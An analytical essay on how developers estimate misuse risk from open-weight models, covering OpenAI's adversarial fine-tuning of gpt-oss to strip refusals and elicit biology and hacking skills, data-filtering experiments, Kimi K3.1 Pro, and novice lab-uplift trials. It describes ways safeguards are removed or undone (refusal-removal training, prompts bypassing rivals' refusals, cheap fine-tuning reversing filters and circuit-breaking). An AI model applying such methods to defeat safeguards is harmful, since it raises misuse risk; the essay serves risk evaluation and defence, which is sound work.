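They used four biology tests of OpenAI's. Most of the questions are harmless proxies, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. These are the results for gpt-oss after the added training:

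| Test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Level with all three |
| Multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 63% and 80% | Between the two | One point above | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 42% and 54% | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
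| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Two of the tests have two baselines, which summarise the experts' performance in different ways. On the multiple-choice test, an individual who did better than four fifths of the experts scored 63%, and the answers that most experts chose scored 80%. On ProtocolQA, the median expert scored 42%, and the other baseline is 54%. OpenAI calls the 54% a consensus of the experts in the model card, while Wallace and colleagues describe it as the score of a strong individual. The difference doesn't affect the result, since every model scored below 42%.

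The two documents also differ on whether o3 scored highest on the multiple-choice test. Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, but in the model card OpenAI names o3 as the best model. Either way, the two models scored about the same.

The largest change was on the long written answers. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, so its score revealed little about what it knew. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of 20%.

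Refusals were rare on the other three tests, so their scores are better evidence of ability. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each describing a common laboratory procedure with a serious error and what happened when somebody carried it out. The model has to explain how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory work provided the baseline. Wallace and colleagues found early on that the model trailed experts most at this kind of troubleshooting, and they added training aimed at it, but the model still fell short of the median expert.

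OpenAI's conclusion depended heavily on ProtocolQA. METR points out that o3, which METR describes as close to the High threshold, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If gpt-oss had passed it, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the model fell short of expert ability. An earlier version of the test had overstated models' abilities, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

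OpenAI also wrote a new test, TroubleshootingBench, partly because models might have seen ProtocolQA's published procedures during pre-training. Scientists wrote down procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. The final comparison has only 52 questions, so each is worth almost two percentage points. A strong expert got about 19 of them right, and no model did as well.

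Wallace and colleagues ran four further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also tested the models by hand and on longer tasks, and found the fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable and less thorough than o3. The overall claim that gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 is therefore fair, despite their close average scores on the four tests.

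### Which part of the training helped

OpenAI gave the model expert data in biology, so the biology results don't directly test easy-to-hard generalization. Still, Wallace and colleagues write that most of the improvement in biology came from the loss of refusals and the web browsing tool, so the specialized training apparently contributed less.

A developer can measure both of the larger effects without imitating a rich adversary, by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse and giving it a browser. An adversary can also get these improvements for less money than expert data would cost, and people had already published versions of other open-weight models that don't refuse. On this evidence, an adversary without expert data would have missed only a small part of the improvement.

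I would not put much weight on that conclusion. The expert data may have helped little because there wasn't enough of it, because it covered the wrong skills, or because gpt-oss had little more biology to bring out. Wallace and colleagues did not report a version trained on easy biology questions alone, or on the expert data without the browser, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. They also had the model answer each multiple-choice question many times and took its most common answer, but this made no difference to the scores.

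### Easier security problems in training, harder ones in the test

The cybersecurity test comes closest to an easy-to-hard experiment in a field where expert knowledge can do harm. It uses capture-the-flag problems from public competitions, in which the solver has to break into a practice system or decode something to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. Finding the flag proves that the attempt worked, so nobody has to grade the answers.

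OpenAI's in-house expert had sorted the problems into high-school, college and professional levels, based on the knowledge and skill they require. A fourth group had no level. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 problems from the high-school and college groups and the group without a level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. They used Cybench, a separate public collection, to decide when to stop training.

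The training raised the score on professional problems only slightly, within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3.

The margin of error may be too small. Wallace and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem while keeping the set of problems the same, so it accounts for luck in the attempts but not in which professional problems were in the test. They also call it a 95% interval, but the calculation they describe, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, gives a 90% interval. Both points make it harder to claim an improvement.

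They then tried the model in five simulated computer networks, where it had to complete several steps to reach a goal. OpenAI rates four as easy and one as medium. Without help, every model, including o3, scored 0%. Wallace and colleagues imply that some models succeeded with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that none did. The zero scores are good evidence that gpt-oss couldn't carry out such tasks on its own. But they can't show whether the training helped, because a model can improve considerably and still score zero on tasks far too hard for it.

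### Why the result says little about easy examples

Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard examples and with using no training examples. OpenAI compared only the original model and a version trained on easier problems. It did not train a version on professional problems, so nobody can calculate how much of the supervision gap the easier problems recovered.

OpenAI's results don't show whether training on easier problems worked nearly as well as training on professional problems would have, or much less well. As a made-up example, suppose the original model solved 40% of the professional problems and the fine-tuned one solved 43%. If training on professional problems would have raised the score to 44%, the easier problems produced 75% of the possible gain. If it would have raised the score to 60%, they produced only 15%.

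The training problems may not all have been easy, either, because the unsorted group could have contained some at a professional level. The levels also describe difficulty for people, which Kordi and colleagues found in other subjects to be a poor guide to difficulty for models.

Wallace and colleagues think that a lack of cybersecurity knowledge wasn't the main thing holding the model back. Most of its failures were more general: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes guessed. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through tasks with tools, so the researchers weren't surprised that training on a few hundred security problems didn't fix these habits. Removing refusals and adding web browsing had helped most in biology, but neither helped here. The original model never refused the security problems, and the fine-tuned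 one didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts and found useful information with it in only 4%.

Another possible explanation is that some training problems were too easy to teach the model anything. It did well on the high-school problems before the added training. Pikus and colleagues found with school maths that a model gains little from reinforcement learning on problems it can already solve. The college problems were probably more useful, but Wallace and colleagues don't report separate results for each level.

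OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, again to problems below the professional level or with no assigned level. This didn't help. In the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, a handful of good solutions from a stronger model was often enough to bring back a hidden ability. The failure here suggests that gpt-oss had no comparable hidden ability to solve professional problems, or at least none that solutions to easier problems could bring out.

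### Success after hundreds of attempts

An adversary may not need a model that succeeds reliably. OpenAI counted a competition problem as solved if the model found the flag at least once in 12 attempts, and Wallace and colleagues estimated how the score would rise with more. They used this formula:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how similar the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less.

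For example, if p is 10%, twelve independent attempts have about a 72% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5, twelve attempts are equivalent to only about 3.5 independent ones, and the chance falls to 31%. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to the model's results and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional problems. According to the model card, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each problem, so this is a long extrapolation, and the researchers call it naive.

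Whether an adversary could practically make 367 attempts depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think that well-resourced attackers could do so when searching public code for weaknesses, because they can work on their own machines, where nobody can see the failures. Hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. The fine-tuned model's score therefore understates what it could do for a patient attacker who works offline. The researchers also had the model choose between several possible next steps as it worked, but apart from retrying, no method they tried added more than four points.

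### A result that aged quickly

OpenAI's hosted models became much better at this kind of problem in the months after the gpt-oss release. TechInformed reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI warned in December that its next models were likely to pose a "high" cybersecurity risk, pointing in particular to their ability to work on their own for longer. This fits the explanation that gpt-oss failed mainly because it was bad at long tasks. A newer open-weight model without that weakness might gain more from security training, or might hardly need it.

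Open-weight models have improved too. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on a set of 70 cybersecurity tasks as the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. The lag was longer in AISI's 2025 tests. OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 therefore can't be carried over to the open-weight models of late 2026.

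### Comparing a trained model with untrained rivals

OpenAI also argued that the release would add little to what people could already download. According to the model card, on most tests at least one existing open-weight model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Someone intent on misuse can use different models for different tasks, so it is reasonable to compare gpt-oss with the best rival on each test.

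But the comparison is uneven. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss and gave it a web browser, but they did not fine-tune any of the rival open-weight models. They did use special prompts to get around the rivals' refusals, and they let DeepSeek R1 browse the web in some tests. They acknowledge that this underestimates what an adversary could get from the rival models.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss but not its rivals makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 on a test and a rival that was not fine-tuned scores 46, the release seems to add 4 points. But if the same fine-tuning would have raised the rival to 52, the release added nothing on that test, because an adversary could already have done better with the rival. Correcting this flaw would therefore strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the marginal risk was small.

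The omission has the opposite effect on estimates of absolute risk. If the rivals' scores are too low, the models people could already download were more dangerous than OpenAI's charts suggest. Wallace and colleagues recognise that developers should also consider absolute risk, because small increases can accumulate.

The comparison may also understate gpt-oss's lead, which would weaken OpenAI's conclusion, because a better team might have got more from the model. I think this error is probably smaller than the one from not fine-tuning the rivals, since OpenAI put a lot of effort into gpt-oss, but nobody has measured either.

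Test scores also don't measure how easily people can run and fine-tune a model, which Wallace and colleagues mention may differ between models. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 have several times as many parameters and need much more hardware. Such differences matter most to an adversary with few resources, who could benefit from a model that is much cheaper to work with even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

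The one clear exception in the biology results is TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rival models, even before the added biology training. The test is small, but its questions had never been published, so memorised answers are less likely to have affected its scores than those of the other tests. The browser may explain part of the lead.

Timing also helped OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss. DeepSeek R1 was initially the main open-weight model OpenAI used for comparison, and SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI relied on them in concluding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. The same model would have had a higher marginal risk if OpenAI had released it a few weeks earlier.

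In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release the model. In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, they instead wrote that the results "led us to believe" that the net new harm was limited. In both versions, they allow for a small increase in biological capabilities.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its methods: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR, which made 17 of the 22, published its own account that October.

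OpenAI asked METR to suggest further tests or ways to bring out more of the model's dangerous abilities, and wanted only suggestions that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. It saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and records of how a different model, o4-mini, had behaved after the same kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI later ran experiments on gpt-oss that took account of the reviewers' advice, and METR judged those from the published paper.

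METR classed six of its recommendations as urgent. OpenAI counted 9 of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to 8:

| Kind of recommendation | Urgent ones adopted | All adopted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bringing out more of the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Further tests | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Reducing the risk | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

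The review seems to have improved the experiment. At METR's request, OpenAI made the training closer to ProtocolQA, checked ProtocolQA itself, and reported figures that separate refusals from lack of ability. Those figures let outsiders see that much of the improvement in biology did not come from new knowledge. But OpenAI adopted only a third of the recommendations for further tests, so it measured a narrower range of abilities than METR wanted.

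OpenAI only partly met one of METR's urgent recommendations, which was to give clear criteria for the High threshold, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and to explain the reasons for them. OpenAI replied that it decides by a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds set in advance, but did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

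This leaves a gap in OpenAI's argument, because outsiders can't tell how far below High the fine-tuned gpt-oss was or what score would have stopped the release. They know that it did no better than o3 on most tests, that OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and that by July 2025 OpenAI was treating another model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A threshold based on experts would also need some justification, because OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, and a model can be worse than an expert and still help a novice.

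METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It says that the approval process did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI asked it to delete a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison was part of METR's description of how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, the point on which METR was least satisfied.

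### A model that someone else has already retrained

METR also describes how a biology start-up might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then publish the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI's threat model excluded actors with more resources than its assumed adversary, so METR was not asked whether such a company could make the model dangerous, on purpose or by accident.

This case matters because an adversary with no expert data and only a few hundred dollars could download the start-up's model and benefit from work that cost millions. Wallace and colleagues note that harmless training in general science or security can produce dangerous abilities as a by-product, so the start-up would not have to intend any harm. OpenAI could not withdraw the resulting model.

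OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models fine-tuned from gpt-oss to classify content according to a written policy. OpenAI decided that its earlier worst-case tests also applied to these models, because it had added no biology or cybersecurity data. That seems reasonable for a modest change, although training on one subject can sometimes improve performance in another. The same reasoning would not apply to the start-up's model, which would have been trained on the kind of data that OpenAI left out.

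## Models trained with hazardous material removed

OpenAI's tests began with a model that already had considerable knowledge of biology. A developer can also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by deleting documents about it from the pre-training data, a method called data filtering. Filtered models can help test the argument about easy examples. If those examples only bring out knowledge a model already has, they should do little for a model that never acquired it.

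### Models that differ in what they read

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For the most heavily filtered model, they removed every document that a keyword search linked to biological threats, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they also removed a lot of harmless biology.

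O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice proxy benchmark. The unfiltered model scored just over 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing. But they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could come close while knowing almost nothing about the subject. They therefore used two stricter versions. One left out questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In the other, the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

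On the version with separate ratings, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the other version, they scored below the unfiltered model, but not as low as models treated with circuit-breaking, the method Hofstätter and colleagues used for their firmer locks. Filtering did not appear to reduce performance outside biology, which O'Brien and colleagues checked using 53 other MMLU subjects and tests of everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension.

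### How long the ignorance lasted

O'Brien and colleagues put 16 solved questions in the prompt, a few more than Hase and colleagues had used to raise scores on college exams. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, and filtering was especially effective when the prompt didn't show the answer options together. The solved questions were like the test questions, so there is little reason to expect easier ones to help more.

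Fine-tuning on harmless text unrelated to biological threats didn't change the filtered models' hazard scores, but the circuit-broken models quickly regained theirs. This fits the distinction between elicitation and teaching. Circuit-breaking leaves knowledge in the model, where almost any further training may elicit it, but unrelated text can't elicit knowledge the filtered models never learned.

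The hardest test fine-tuned the models on the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, using 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant throughout. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, however, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat the same figures as the training needed to recover the lost performance. It seems safest to read the result as a long delay before that performance returns.

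Overcoming the delay takes little computing. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost at less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred training steps can run thousands, but they think data is the more serious obstacle. WMDP and its accompanying datasets, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly hazardous material might take more expertise to assemble, but they also say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

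Needing such data would be a real barrier for a low-resource adversary. O'Brien and colleagues didn't fine-tune the filtered models on easy biology questions, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether easy examples could overcome that barrier. But a few school-level questions probably wouldn't restore much, because large amounts of relevant material worked slowly and irrelevant material didn't work at all.

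Such a test would also need careful scoring. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filtered models by training them on deliberately false biology, but this failed, and the models' hazard scores often went up. The false documents can't have taught them correct answers. The researchers suspect that biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Easy biology questions might raise a filtered model's score in the same way without restoring any of the missing knowledge.

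### Information that the user supplies

Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but not its ability to use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but none of the defences, alone or in combination, withstood every attack the researchers tried.

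The researchers point out that if a model can find hazardous information with a search tool, a person usually can too, so the model may add little. That is fair for their test, because they designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. It is less reassuring for a strong model that can read dozens of papers and work out how they fit together, which a novice may not be able to do.

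### Halving the biology in gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the pre-training data for gpt-oss, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity material, and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To look for an effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that did about as well on general science and maths tests but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way. They trained o4-mini not to refuse, using the same data as for gpt-oss, and expected it to do better at biology. But gpt-oss did about as well at biology as its general ability would predict.

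Reducing the amount of material on a subject can leave most of its facts in the training data, because most facts appear in more than one document. Suppose a developer deletes half of all biology documents at random. A fact that appears in only one document has a 50% chance of surviving, compared with 97% for a fact in five documents and 99.9% for a fact in ten. Common facts therefore usually remain in the training data, but in fewer documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents by subject, so they were much more likely to remove every copy of a fact.

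Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering did not easily make the model safer, but that adversaries may not quickly gain much either by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The point about adversaries makes sense for the kind of material OpenAI halved, because if the model did just as well with half of it, the other half may add little. It doesn't follow for the hazardous documents OpenAI tried to remove, since those might contain facts the model has never seen. The finding also rests on a comparison of just two models, which may differ in other ways that affect their biology scores.

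### Later evidence is less favourable to filtering alone

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. They trained models with up to about a billion parameters after removing the fifth of the training text that was most medical. For some models, they also added a step called suppression, which pushed the model away from predicting medical text correctly at regular intervals during pre-training. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model had to be trained on before it could predict new medical text as well as a model trained on unfiltered text.

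| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is about as much text as a novel, which makes filtering alone look much weaker than it did in the 2025 experiment. Part of the difference probably comes from the measure. This experiment measured how well models predicted medical articles, which can improve as a model picks up vocabulary and style without learning many medical facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues scored answers to questions. The models were also much smaller. The comparison between the two defences is more informative. Suppression became more durable as the models grew, and at the largest size it took about 20 times as much text to undo, while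 filtering alone became no more durable.

Glarou and Jaggi argue that filtering falls short partly because a model still learns some of the removed subject from the remaining text. In their experiment, stronger measures against medical knowledge also weakened the model's knowledge of ordinary biology somewhat, because the two subjects overlap.

Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins much as chatbots learn from text. Developers usually release them with open weights, and some already leave out viral data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. The models were worse at tasks involving viruses but almost unchanged on other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. In the largest model, over three quarters of the drop in performance came from a single family of viruses,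 so the filtering had a narrower effect than the average suggests.

The filtering was also reversible. Further training on the relevant data restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest model. This contradicts *Deep Ignorance* less than it first appears to, since O'Brien and colleagues also expected data to be a greater obstacle than computing. But it means filtering offers much less protection in fields where the removed data is easy to get.

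Their results also give a rare estimate of how much general learning can make up for missing data. In one test, the researchers measured how well the models' predictions of the effects of mutations correlated with laboratory results. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for the filtered ones. The filtered models therefore improved about 36% as much without training on viral proteins, though the uncertainty range is 13% to 60%.

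### Kimi K3.1 Pro and cyberattack material

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

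Moonshot also trained a version without the removal, which few developers have done in public. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on the company's own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
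| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the hazardous material prevented about a sixth of the gain from the new training, or 9.5 of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have added to the score. The removal looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% of tasks to 19%. It also reduced marginal risk, at least on this test, because it lowered the model's score from slightly above DeepSeek's to slightly below it.

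Moonshot removed security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only after pre-training, so the model presumably retained whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. Moonshot's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, meaning training after the general first stage. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot removed the security data from the reinforcement learning tasks and from "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training.

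The 81% score therefore has at least two possible explanations. General coding practice may have given the model new skills that also work for hacking, or it may have brought out security knowledge that K3 already had but used badly. Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to the security data in the two stages. Most of the growth remained after the company tried to remove that data, so either it missed much of the data or most of the growth came from general coding practice.

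Tests by government evaluators also suggest that the released model is much more capable than its predecessor, Kimi K3. In results published by NIST, the US standards agency, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the new model matched a leading Anthropic model from June 2026 on three newer simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so, though neither model completed the hardest network. Because NIST and AISI used different networks, the results don't show exactly how much Kimi improved. They also can't show how much better the new model would have done if hazardous material had not been removed from its training data.

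### Why hacking may be harder to filter out than biology

A developer could delete every document about hacking from a model's training data and still leave most of what a hacker needs. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires reading code, working out what it does and trying things, and developers want a coding model to be good at all of these. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) use coding as their example of a valuable ability that people can also use for attacks. The model often has access to the program, and it can run an attempt and check right away whether it worked.

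Dangerous biology seems to depend more on facts that someone had to discover by experiment. A language model can't work out the result of a particular experiment from general principles, and it can't repeat the experiment on its own. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge like this, which comes from a small share of the training documents. They expect it to work less well against general tendencies such as offensive language. When they tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for harmful content, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning.

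The fields probably differ only in degree. Spotting a mistake in a laboratory procedure takes ordinary biology and careful reasoning, and a model can still learn both from training data that excludes material on biological threats. An attack on a particular system can also depend on obscure facts, though a model may be able to look them up.

The difference is also less clear than the experiments suggest. O'Brien and colleagues tested biology with factual questions, where filtering is likely to appear most effective, while Moonshot tested hacking with practical tasks, which depend more on general skill. Moonshot's model was also about 400 times as large, and Moonshot removed security data only from the later stages of training. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between near-chance scores in biology and 81% in hacking.

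## Whether test scores predict what novices can do in a laboratory

Most of the biology results so far come from proxy benchmarks with written questions. The argument about low-resource adversaries therefore also depends on whether a model that gains ten points on expert questions becomes more useful to a person who wants to do harm.

By 2025, AI models scored too high on written tests for the results to be reassuring. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says that the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts with doctorates on AISI's own troubleshooting questions, where the experts averaged 44%. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out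 that the models would give meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons.

### Novices answering expert questions

A model that beats experts on a test might still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). They gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices could use leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet.

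Access to models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds; the share of correct answers rose by a factor of about three and a half. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On one virology test, they scored 28%, compared with 22% for experts and 5% for novices without models.

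Models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while a model working by itself scored 49%, so these novices had access to better answers than the ones they submitted.

The study was small. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, and another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. But AISI found something similar when it asked non-experts to write plans for an experiment. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan.

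### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage holds in practical work. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. The research non-profit Active Site ran this one over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience.

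The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that require some of the skills needed to produce a virus. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The companies' safety filters were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

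Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, as did five of the 76 without. The table gives the rates for each task, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
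| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

For the main outcome, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models was the observed 6.6%, the interval puts the rate with models between just under 2% and about 17%. With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher success rate.

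The trial found no significant difference, but that does not show that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant result, and even if they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

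### Results that lean the other way

People with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on the first core task. It fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions (80% with models against 63% without). People with models also completed this task about six days sooner on average.

I would treat these results as suggestive. The significance tests were one-sided, so a benefit could reach significance more easily than in a test for a difference in either direction. This was also one of several comparisons.

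Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people completed the step in the group with models for 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so the same few people can produce a lead on many steps. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gave a probability of some benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

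After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one analysis. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models on individual tasks, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

The successes also seem to have come from a few unusually able people. Nobody could attempt the third core task without completing the first. If success on the second and third tasks had otherwise been unrelated, about 3% of people with models and 2% of those without would have completed all three, but 5% and 7% did. Very few people are involved, but this suggests that an average novice is a poor guide to what the most capable novices can do.

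### What the trial can say about misuse

Nobody fine-tuned the models in this trial, so the trial doesn't test whether training on easy examples makes a model more helpful in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and mention that newer models with specialised biology training make fewer mistakes.

The participants may also have used the models badly. Despite four hours of training, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. METR, one of whose researchers was a senior author of the trial, adds that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Someone determined to misuse a model could spend longer learning to use it, or wait for those tools.

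Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for a real adversary. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, the researchers simplified some tasks, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. This probably raised success rates in both groups. The effect on the difference between the groups is less clear, because a model might help a great deal, or hardly at all, with the parts the trial left out.

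The trial also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who could judge a model's advice and ask better questions but need less help.

AISI reports more worrying results from its internal studies. It says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the first core task and found no clear sign of it. AISI has published few details, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. People who persist with a difficult task may also ask the model more questions, so their persistence could explain their success.

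### Why written answers and practical work come apart

The novices in the written study and the laboratory trial used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences in the tasks and the people probably explain the different results more than the models do.

The expert who writes a test question has already noticed the problem, decided which details matter and described them in the right vocabulary. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know that anything is wrong, or may leave out the one detail that would explain it. An expert can also spot a mistake in the model's answer that a novice would follow for days.

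Some laboratory skills are also physical, or depend on recognising what healthy material looks like. Researchers call this tacit knowledge, and people usually learn it by watching and practising. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

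*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis of the trial, attributes some of the failures to something other than a lack of tacit knowledge. Many people had taken the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. If they were right, better models might change little, because written advice can't give novices manual skill. For the reanalysis, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague examined the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on whether participants chose the right materials and method, a step in the second core task that requires no manual skill.

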